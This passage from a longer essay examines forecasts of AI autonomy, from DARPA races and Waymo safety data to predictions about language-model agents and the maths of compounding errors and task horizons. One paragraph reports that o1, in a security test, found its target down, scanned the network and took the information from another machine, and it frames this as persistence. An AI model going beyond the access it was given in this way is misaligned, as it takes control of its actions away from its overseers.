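In March 2004, DARPA returned to the problem with a 142-mile race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best of them, from Carnegie Mellon, got a little over seven miles before getting stuck on an embankment. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours. Stanley used lasers to find flat ground near the car. Its software learned what that ground looked like to the camera and found more of it farther ahead, so the car could drive faster than it could have with lasers alone. A forecast based on the first race would have been far too pessimistic. The second race was still simplified,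 since DARPA supplied the route as a list of coordinates and kept other traffic off it.

Google began its self-driving project in 2009 and hired heavily from the teams in these races. In September 2012, Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said that ordinary people would be able to experience the technology within five years. Mitchell collects several later forecasts, including ones from Nissan, Business Insider and Elon Musk.

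| Forecast | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Selected Phoenix residents could ride, with an employee at the wheel |
| Nissan's chief executive, 2015: ready with autonomous driving by 2020 | Nissan sold a motorway system that needed an attentive driver |
| Business Insider, 2016: 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020 | Test fleets and one small public service |
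| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels in a taxi service by 2021 | None in service, and Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Musk, 2019: over a million Teslas with full self-driving within a year | Every Tesla needed a driver ready to take over |

Brin's forecast was the closest. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened the first driverless service for the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an article by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) about its own study. If Brin meant a car with nobody at the wheel, he was about three years early. Forecasts of millions of cars were much less accurate. Tesla began taxi rides in Austin only in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat.

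Some of the confusion comes from the word "self-driving", which is close to a wishful mnemonic. Engineers distinguish Level 2 systems, which steer and brake while a person watches the road, from Level 4 systems, such as Waymo's, which do all the driving without supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere a person can, doesn't exist yet. Many people took the forecasts of the 2010s to mean Level 5, but they got Level 4 cars in part of one metropolitan area.

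### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is now a large business compared with earlier robot ventures. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that it gave 15 million rides in 2025 and operates in 15 American cities. In China, Baidu's driverless service was already giving about 250,000 rides a week by late 2025. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. The cars carried no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove there. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on the division that includes Waymo and other businesses. The slow spread of these cars is therefore partly due to cost, as well as the difficulty of driving.

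IIHS researchers found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places between 2021 and 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher. The researchers had to judge from written reports which crashes were serious enough to count. Only Waymo had supplied its mileage, so the result can't be extended to other companies. Waymo itself reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Quartz (2026) points out that the cars travel only on roads that have been mapped in advance, which limits the comparison with people, who can drive on any road.

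Some of these rides are not fully autonomous. When a car encounters something confusing, it can send a question to a remote employee, who guides the car by answering but doesn't drive it.

California banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, after three of its cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere. It had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*).

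Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or an injury. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes a second recall, for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The remedy for the first is to keep the cars off freeways, and there is no remedy yet for the second.

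Moravec's paradox explains the early history of driverless cars better than it explains these incidents. RALPH and the land vehicle had trouble detecting the road. A car that drives round a moving line of police vehicles has probably detected them well enough to avoid hitting them. It seems to lack the understanding that they are there to hold the traffic back, which is closer to ordinary social knowledge than to perception.

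### Why each extra nine took so long

Engineers describe reliability in nines. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. At 400,000 rides a week, two nines would mean 4,000 failed rides a week, four nines would mean 40, and six nines would mean about one every two and a half weeks.

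RALPH needed a person to steer for about one mile in 55. According to IIHS figures, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or about one per 780,000 miles, compared with about one per 250,000 for human drivers. Needing help and crashing are different kinds of failure, so the ratio between RALPH's figure and Waymo's isn't meaningful. But the comparison gives an idea of how much a car that could steer itself for 98% of the distance still had to improve.

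Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving software for five years, and his forecast for AI agents draws on that experience. He said in 2025 that every nine of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. On that view, most of the work remains after a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time.

Rare situations are one reason. Suppose the situations a car encounters fall into types, and the *k*-th most common type occurs in a share of trips proportional to 1/*k*². If engineers deal with the most common types first, and the car fails in every type they haven't reached, then it fails on about 0.6/*K* of trips after they have dealt with *K* types. The table uses this formula.

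| Reliability | Types the car must handle | How often the rarest of them appears |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 60 | once in 6,000 trips |
| 99.9% | about 600 | once in 600,000 trips |
| 99.99% | about 6,000 | once in 60 million trips |

Each additional nine of reliability requires the software to handle ten times as many types of situation, and the rarest of them appears a hundred times less often, so engineers may have to wait a long time to see it. Real roads needn't follow this formula. It is also too pessimistic, because software that learns from examples can handle situations it was not trained on if they resemble familiar ones. Larger fleets and simulators also help by producing rare events sooner. These factors may explain why the work per nine stays constant instead of growing as it does in the formula.

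A second reason is that a car has no action that is always safe. Even stopping is dangerous on a freeway. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began pulling over to the kerb as a safety measure and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet.

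Relying on remote staff can fail too. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through thousands of dark junctions, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog built up and cars stood still in the road.

The third reason is that failures can do serious harm, so engineers can't learn by letting the car fail. Cruise lost its California permits within weeks of its crash, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Proving that a car is safe enough is also slow. If people die at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that a car is no worse than that, it must drive until this chance falls to 5%, which takes about 3/*r* miles without a death. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute,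 used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo reached about that distance only in 2026, over several versions of its software, and a new version in principle restarts the count. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so evidence on them builds up much faster.

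### What carries over to software agents

Much software work lacks the features that made driving slow to automate. An agent can work on a copy of the database, and an engineer can restore last night's backup if the result is bad. The agent can also try again, while a car gets one attempt at each junction. If an agent succeeds in half its attempts at a task and a program can reliably tell whether an attempt worked, the chance of at least one success is over 99% after seven attempts and 99.9% after ten. Each further tenfold cut in the chance of failure takes three or four more attempts. Developers can also let an agent fail millions of times in training without hurting anybody, which no carmaker can do on a public road. These are strong reasons to expect agents to become reliable faster than cars did, at least on tasks where success can be checked.

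The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but models such as GPT-5 fail some tasks every time, so repeating those doesn't help. It also requires a check that catches the errors that matter, and comparing record totals would have missed the errors in the "last contact" dates.

Some actions on a computer, like some in driving, cannot be undone, such as a payment that has cleared or an email that a customer has read. An agent may not have a safe default either, because stopping halfway through a migration can leave staff without a working database.

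The problem of rare situations applies almost unchanged to office work, because offices produce as many oddities as roads do. A single flaw can also affect every copy of a model, as it can a whole fleet of cars. One weakness in handling closed lanes took thousands of cars off the freeways at once. Similarly, a tired engineer who misreads a column spoils one migration, but a model that misreads such columns may do it for every company that uses it.

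Driverless cars became autonomous by working under limited conditions first, and agents may well do the same. But Waymo can draw its limits on a map, and it could remove freeways when they proved too difficult. An employer who wants to give an agent only the tasks it can handle has a harder time identifying them in advance, because a task such as a migration can look routine until something goes wrong partway through.

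## Predictions about language-model agents since 2023

OpenAI tried to build agents for ordinary computer work before it had a model that could read. In December 2016 it released Universe, a platform on which programs used a computer as a person does, through screen pixels and a virtual keyboard and mouse. *Universe* (2016) describes about a thousand environments, most of them simple browser games, and also 80 small web tasks, ranging from clicking a particular button to replying to a contact in a simulated email program. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in earlier environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told MIT Technology Review that the most important product of Universe would be general-purpose algorithms that could do this.

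The agents usually began with no knowledge. They acted at random through tens of millions of trials and learned to repeat whatever earned a reward. This worked in games where the score changes every few seconds. One agent trained for an hour on a sped-up version of Pong and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored −11 at that speed. On some of the web tasks, random actions rarely led to any reward, so OpenAI's researchers had to train the agents to copy recordings of people instead.

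A rough calculation explains the difference. Suppose that replying to an email takes six correct clicks, and that the screen offers 20 places to click at each step. An agent clicking at random will get the whole sequence right about once in 64 million attempts, and until then it has nothing to learn from. An agent that can read the word "Reply" mostly avoids this problem because it doesn't have to click at random.

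Andrej Karpathy worked on the web tasks before he went to Tesla. In Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy calls the project "way too early" and says that developers have to train the language model first and build the agent on top of it. Companies now build computer-using agents in this order, which is the reverse of what Rodney Brooks recommended. Universe therefore gives the belief in fast autonomy some real support, since machines learned to act on a computer much more easily once they could read and reason, but it provides little evidence about how long the remaining work takes.

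### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks programmers were running it in loops. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, wrote BabyAGI, and Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, wrote AutoGPT. BabyAGI's user typed in a goal. The program asked GPT-4 to carry out the first task on a list, stored the result, asked GPT-4 to list any new tasks needed in light of that result, had it prioritize the list, and began again. AutoGPT was similar but could also search the web and save files.

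Fortune (2023) said BabyAGI could plan and run a campaign to gain Twitter followers, or set up and run a content marketing business. By mid-April, about 74,000 people had bookmarked AutoGPT on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, compared with 65,000 for PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build AI models.

Some readers of Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AutoGPT*, an essay from that month, stated the belief plainly in the comments. One concluded that creating an agent was "apparently already a solved problem" and that only a robust way of generating feasible plans was missing. Another predicted that once AutoGPT became cheaper and better at discarding useless actions, it would probably amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a person.

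The programs finished very little. The newsletter GenAI Catalyst quoted a user for whom AutoGPT had not completed anything, and complained that such agents started every job from scratch instead of reusing sequences of actions that had worked. Developers in Chatterjee's *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet* reported that AutoGPT often ran in circles for long periods without producing a result. *Agents on the Brain*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, described the problem under the heading "Logical reasoning != good execution" ("!=" means "does not equal"). According to the article, GPT-4 could in principle break a job into steps, but as an agent it struggled to carry them out. It repeated the same task because it failed to step back when it should have, or it made up a step and got stuck because nothing outside the loop corrected it.

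These are anecdotes, mostly from people who had used the programs for a few weeks, but they match what METR's researchers later found when they read GPT-4's failed runs. In many of those runs, GPT-4 just repeated one useless action.

Mowshowitz noted at the time that few people were boasting of results. He still expected that AutoGPT's real accomplishments "won't stay non-existent for long", and that better memory, focus and self-checking would bring several large jumps in ability even if the model stayed the same. He also said that people tinkering with such programs would soon learn which difficulties lay in the model and which needed only a better scaffold. Many of the difficulties turned out to lie in the model, since two years of work on scaffolds did not make GPT-4 dependable on long jobs, while later models have done well in loops not much more complicated than AutoGPT's.

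Defenders of the belief can reply, probably rightly, that GPT-4 did not reason well enough for AutoGPT to be a fair test. But few enthusiasts thought so in April 2023. Like Simon with the Logic Theorist, they had seen a machine produce good plans and assumed that machine reasoning was mostly solved.

### OpenAI's levels and the "drop-in remote worker"

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a five-level scale for tracking its progress. The list in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) puts agents directly after "reasoners". Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, reported that executives placed the company on level one but close to level two, which they defined as solving basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools. Goldman compared the scale with one from Google DeepMind, which grades systems by how well they perform, from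 "emerging" to "superhuman". OpenAI's scale implies that reasoning comes before acting, while a scale based on performance doesn't put the two in any order.

The definition of level three was less clear. The document that Axios listed describes agents as "systems that can take actions", which AutoGPT already was. Quartz reported a much harder standard, AI that can act for "several days" on a user's behalf. Altman said that September that level two "enables level three relatively quickly", a prediction that was already met under the first definition and very ambitious under the second. He gave no date, but he may not have meant months, because Axios reported that in the same appearance he compared o1 with GPT-2, a model from 2019, and told people to expect similar improvement over the coming years.

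The same article contains a small piece of evidence for his view. In a security test, OpenAI had asked o1 to break into a program running on a particular virtual computer. The target had stopped running, so o1 scanned the network, found another machine and got the information from there. AutoGPT's users would have welcomed that kind of persistence, although OpenAI reported it partly as a warning.

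Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, gave the belief its most detailed defence in June 2024. His argument, in Situational Awareness' *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, runs roughly as follows:

1. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, models went from the level of a preschool child to that of a good high-school student.
2. Spending on computing power and better training methods will produce a jump of about the same size by the end of 2027.
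3. Today's models are also "hobbled". They have abilities they cannot use, because they lack memory, tools and time to think.
4. Removing these handicaps, which he calls "unhobbling", is comparatively easy.
5. So by 2027 there will be a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company like a new employee and works alone on projects for weeks.

The argument's claim about autonomy depends on the fourth premise. Aschenbrenner had some evidence for it. METR had tested several versions of GPT-4 on agent tasks, and the success rate rose from 5% for the basic model to 20% for the version OpenAI released, and then to nearly 40% with further training and better tools and scaffolds. All of these versions used the same underlying model, so a lot of its ability had been going unused.

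Aschenbrenner was most hopeful about giving models more time to think. If a person thinks at 100 tokens (words or word fragments) a minute, a forty-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens, and a few million would be several months' work. GPT-4 could use only a few hundred coherently, or a few minutes' worth. Aschenbrenner thought a modest amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan and correct itself over millions of tokens, since it "just needs to learn a few extra skills". Reasoning models such as o1, released three months after his forecast, strongly supported this part of it.

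A person who works on something for three months does more than think. In the overnight migration, the agent could find out what the "last contact" column really held only by looking at the data and noticing that it was odd. The two sides disagree about whether the missing skills are few and easy to learn, and Aschenbrenner offered much less evidence on this than on computing power. He acknowledged that the error bars were large and that unhobbling might stall, leaving "expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers".

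### The "year of agents"

Altman begins his January 2025 blog post *Reflections* with the arrival of models that can do complex reasoning. He later suggests that agents might start to "join the workforce" before the end of 2025 and have a real effect on what businesses produce. His use of "may" and "first" makes the forecast more cautious than the headlines about it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was less guarded and declared 2025 the year of agents, according to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*.

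The general-purpose agents of 2025 were weak. In January, OpenAI released a feature for scheduling tasks in ChatGPT, which early users found unreliable. Later that month it released Operator, which used a web browser through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, much as the Universe agents had. In OpenAI's own tests, the model behind Operator completed 38% of a set of ordinary computer tasks, compared with 72% for people. That was far better than anything Universe produced, but not good enough for an employer to leave the agent working unsupervised.

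Agents did better at programming. By October 2025, Karpathy was using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex every day and called them extremely impressive. That month, the programmer Simon Willison decided that 2025 had been the year of agents after all, then read Karpathy's prediction that agents would take a decade. Willison (2025) attributed the disagreement to different definitions. He counted any model that uses tools in a loop as an agent, while Karpathy meant something "like an employee or an intern" to whom one could hand over the work.

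Even at OpenAI, agents had changed little by the end of the year Altman forecast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median member of its research staff, ranked by use of agents, was using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median member was using more than $600 of computing a day. If Altman's forecast is about companies' output, it was early by perhaps half a year at his own company, where conditions were especially favorable.

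### Three sceptical forecasts

In January 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, agreed with enthusiasts that agents would eventually do a huge fraction of human knowledge work and be worth trillions. But he denied that this would happen in 2025, 2026 or 2027, and thought it probably would not happen this decade, "except in narrow use cases". He expected only unreliable demonstrations in 2025. He argued that an agent needs common sense, sound reasoning and a firm grasp of what its user wants, and that language models had been failing at these for years. In particular, he said, they made things up, and nobody had a principled way to prevent it.

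He was right about Operator and similar agents. The prediction that there would be only demonstrations was wrong for programming, where people were using agents for real work before the end of the year. The exception for narrow uses may cover this, but programming is a large part of the economy to call a narrow use, and a forecast with such an exception is hard to refute.

Two months later, Ruthenis (2025) made a more specific argument in *A Bear Case*, posted on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to make models into reliable tools for certain fixed tasks, but not to improve them at work whose results are hard to check. Ruthenis described real agency as staying on target after a task has become far more complicated than anything the model has memorised, and argued that models were no better at this than they had been in 2022 and that coding agents broke down once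 a program grew complex enough. Ruthenis therefore forecast that language models would be useful tools by the 2030s, but that current methods would produce neither broad agents nor "autonomous 10x engineers", programmers ten times as productive as normal ones.

As one supporting argument, Ruthenis wrote that if models had contained any seed of autonomy, the crudest AutoGPT set-up of early 2023 would have brought it out. But an experiment on a 2023 model can't rule out that models will acquire the ability through training by 2026.

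Ruthenis wrote in the essay that the other predictions might fail if mathematics were "solved", an outcome whose consequences Ruthenis could not estimate. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Few people would call mathematics solved, so the condition hasn't strictly been met, and mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check. Still, Ruthenis did not expect events to come this close to meeting it, which is a reason to trust the remaining predictions less.

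Karpathy based his forecast more on experience than on theory. He told Patel that the industry was over-predicting and that this would be the "decade of agents". He said the agents of October 2025 lacked intelligence, could not use a computer properly, and had no continual learning, so a user could not tell them something and expect them to remember it. He considered all these problems solvable. Asked why solving them should take ten years and not one or fifty, he said he had watched predictions come out for about 15 years and that, when he averaged it all, it "just feels like a decade to me".

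Intuition of this sort deserves some weight, because a forecaster who assumed in 2012 that driverless cars would miss every announced date would have done well. But the forecast about programming began to look slow almost immediately. In January 2026 Karpathy wrote on X that in November he had been doing about 80% of his programming by hand, with autocomplete, and that by December agents were doing about 80% of it. He was describing a tool he supervised, so the change doesn't contradict what he had said about employees. But it suggests that even a careful observer who used the tools daily had little warning of an improvement two months away.

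### Coding agents overtake a forecast

Unlike Altman, Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecaster now at METR, underestimated how fast AI would improve. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. On 5 March Cotra (2026) withdrew her forecast as much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

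Going from five hours to 24 takes about two and a quarter doublings. Progress up to Opus 4.6 had covered one and a quarter of them in ten weeks, so one more doubling in ten months would have been enough to reach 24 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, and Cotra did not take it literally, but she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess for December was more than 100 hours.

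Agents' work on large software projects had also influenced her. They had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions), and had converted a large game to run on a different system. Each project would have taken a person weeks or months, and the agents did them imperfectly but better than most people had expected. These projects are hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's remark that coding agents break down on complex programs. They fit the rest of *A Bear Case* better, because somebody had specified each task very precisely, and a compiler is easy to check by giving it programs to translate.

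### The automated research intern

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI met the first deadline and announced it on 6 September 2026. The company defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

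When a company meets its own target, readers may suspect that it changed the target. OpenAI did not change the length of the tasks, which Heaven (2026) had already reported as "a few days" in March, in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. It is less clear whether the degree of independence stayed the same, because Heaven describes an "autonomous" intern, while OpenAI's announcement describes an automated one that works under direction.

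The difference matters because people were still intervening. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning. But agents were doing some work that people used to do. One team stopped holding help sessions for colleagues because agents were good enough at fixing problems with research software. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, though eWeek points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

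It is fair to call the agent an intern, because interns normally need help with most half-day jobs. The agent has not yet reached level three if that means acting for several days on somebody's behalf. It may take a few hours to do a task that would take a person three days, with a researcher correcting it twice along the way.

### How the forecasts did

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

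| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Zvi, April 2023: AutoGPT and its successors will soon have real accomplishments | "Not for long" | About two years early, and then mostly in programming |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024: a drop-in remote worker that can work alone for weeks | End of 2027 | Not yet due. Research agents do tasks worth days of human work, with people steering |
| Altman, September 2024: agents follow reasoners "relatively quickly" | None | Fair for supervised coding agents, which took off within about 15 months. Not yet true of agents left alone for days |
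| Altman, January 2025: the first agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Early. Programmers used agents daily, but the large change came in 2026 |
| Marcus, January 2025: only unreliable demonstrations this year | End of 2025 | Right about general-purpose agents, wrong about programming |
| Marcus, January 2025: agents probably won't do a huge share of knowledge work this decade, except in narrow uses | End of 2029 | Open |
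| *A Bear Case*, March 2025: no broad agents or autonomous 10x engineers from current methods | 2030s | Open, but coding agents and mathematics have gone further than it expected |
| Karpathy, October 2025: agents that can replace an employee or intern need about a decade | About 2035 | Open. Coding has moved faster than he expected |
| Altman, October 2025: an intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | Reached on schedule, with frequent intervention |
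| Cotra, January 2026: a 24-hour time horizon on software tasks | End of 2026 | Withdrawn in March as too low |

Ten forecasts from eminent or widely read people are not a fair sample, and several are too vague to score strictly, but the errors clearly run in both directions. Up to 2025, the optimists' predicted dates were mostly too early. The forecasts that proved too low concern programming, and actual progress exceeded them within a year, in Cotra's case within two months. Someone who added several years to every predicted date because driverless cars had been delayed would have been badly wrong about coding agents.

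Coding also accounts for most of what the optimists got right. Willison (2026) calls 2026 the year that programming with agents "really took off", at OpenAI and nearly everywhere else. No forecast of an agent that takes over ordinary office work has yet come true on time. Ruthenis predicted roughly this gap, arguing that training works best where a program can check the result, but greatly underestimated how capable agents would become at programming. The gap may also exist because programmers build these agents, test them on their own work and know when to interrupt them, advantages that an accounts department lacks. If that is the main reason, office work may be only a year or two behind, but the delay could be much longer if the main reason is that office work is harder for a program to check.

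Altman's success with the research intern also differs from a good prediction, because he was setting a goal for a company he runs, while Cotra was forecasting what other people would build. OpenAI could choose the tasks, use as much computing power as they needed, and keep researchers on hand to step in when the agent failed. The result shows that OpenAI could plan its own progress eleven months ahead, which few people in the field could have done in 2023. It is weaker evidence about firms that have to use an agent as supplied and can't spare an expert to watch it.

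## Reliability and how small error rates add up

A firm that lets an agent work without expert supervision needs to know how often the agent will fail. Short tests are a poor guide, because a long job has many steps and one bad step may ruin the whole job. If any mistake is fatal, even an agent that gets 99 in 100 steps right will fail at nearly two out of three 100-step jobs.

### From step accuracy to task success

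The arithmetic behind that figure rests on simple assumptions. The agent gets every step right with the same probability *p*, a mistake on one step doesn't change the odds on the next, and the agent never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting the first two steps right is then *p* × *p*, the chance of getting three right is *p*³, and a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. To find the longest task that the agent completes with probability *s*, set *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and take logarithms:

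*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

With a step accuracy of 0.99 and a success rate of 50%, this is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Cutting an agent's error rate by a factor of ten lets it complete about ten times as many steps before it makes an error, so an accuracy gain of less than one percentage point can greatly increase its autonomy.

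The overnight migration loads its records in 400 batches. If each batch is a step, an agent with 95% step accuracy has about one chance in 800 million of loading them all correctly, and one with 99% accuracy still succeeds less than 2% of the time. At 99.9% it succeeds 67% of the time, and at 99.99%, 96%. Somebody who tested the agent only on whole migrations would see almost no improvement as its step accuracy rose from 90% to 98%, and would then see it become useful as accuracy rose from 98% to nearly 100%. This is a reasonable argument that autonomy could follow quickly from steady improvements in reasoning. But a company that wanted the migration to work 99% of the time would need an agent that made only one error in about 40,000 steps.

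People have drawn opposite conclusions from this formula. In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar reasoning to argue that language models which write one token after another are doomed, because their errors compound. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same mathematics makes small improvements valuable. An agent that completes 64-step tasks half the time has to raise its step accuracy only from 98.9% to 99.5% to complete 128-step tasks at the same rate. A test made of short questions would show a gain of about half a point, and people might conclude that progress was stalling even though the agent could now manage tasks twice as long.

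LeCun's conclusion holds only if the error rate stops falling at some level above zero, while the hopeful conclusion holds only if the rate keeps halving. Deciding between them requires evidence about how models learn, which the formula doesn't provide.

The formula also requires a count of steps, but a step can be defined in different ways. Loading a batch could be one step, or a thousand if each record counts separately.

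### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, as METR does, instead of counting steps. He proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that length, however far it has already got. The agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then its half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. If the half-life is *h*, the agent completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*).

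Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. We can also use the model to convert between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon about a seventieth, and each further nine of reliability divides the length by about ten.

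When Ord was writing, METR's measurements showed the 50% horizon doubling every seven months. At that rate, these ratios imply that agents would succeed at 80% of tasks of a given length about a year after they first succeeded at half of them. They would reach 99% after about four years, and each additional nine would take two more years. Faster doubling would shorten all these waits in proportion. The half-life model is consistent with Karpathy's remark that every nine takes about the same amount of work, and it supports the weak version of the belief in fast autonomy better than the strong one.

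Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also noted that the people METR had timed did better than they would have if their risk of failure were constant. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, and more than a fifth succeeded at tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so with a constant risk only about 0.4% would succeed (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which seems to be a mistake). People may be better at recovering from mistakes, but the figures also combine people of different ability, and the most able would account for most of the successes on the longest tasks.

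The model makes a prediction that METR's figures can test, since METR reports horizons at both 50% and 80%. When GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on LessWrong reported its horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The last row uses METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant risk | 80% horizon measured |
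|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

Ord considered the first of these gaps within the margin of error. The others are in the same direction and harder to dismiss. Kwa and colleagues also found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant risk of failure would make them about three times shorter.

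The figures for Opus 4.6 are the most striking and the least certain. Taken at face value, the February figures mean that it succeeded at half of the tasks that take people just over 14 hours but failed at a fifth of those that take about one. If its risk of failure had been constant, it would have failed at only about 5% of the one-hour tasks. METR corrected a statistical mistake on 3 March, and two days later Cotra used a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is close to the February estimate. But even with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, constant risk would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours.

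### Varied difficulty or changing risk

The obvious explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is likely to get through the next. Ord came to accept this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He dropped the assumption of constant risk after another analyst fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard formula with an extra number, *k*, that describes how risk changes over time. A *k* of 1 means constant risk, and a *k* below 1 means falling risk. *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and was about 0.37 for people.

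With *k* at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon. That gives 21 minutes for GPT-5, close to the measured 25, but more than two hours for Opus 4.6, which remains a puzzle. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had already puzzled Ord because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was only average.

Another explanation doesn't require the risk of failure to fall during a task. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks, which suit it badly, and 20 hours on the other half, which suit it well. The risk is constant within each task. Averaged over all the tasks, the agent reaches 50% success at 118 minutes and 80% at 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, the same as GPT-5's. The risk only seems to fall because the longer tasks that the agent still completes are mostly the ones that suit it. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the first paper.

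*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't distinguish between risk that falls during a task and tasks that differ in difficulty. In one simulation, Zhao kept the risk constant within each task and varied only the difficulty between tasks. A Weibull fit to the results gave a *k* of 0.53, which looks like strongly falling risk.

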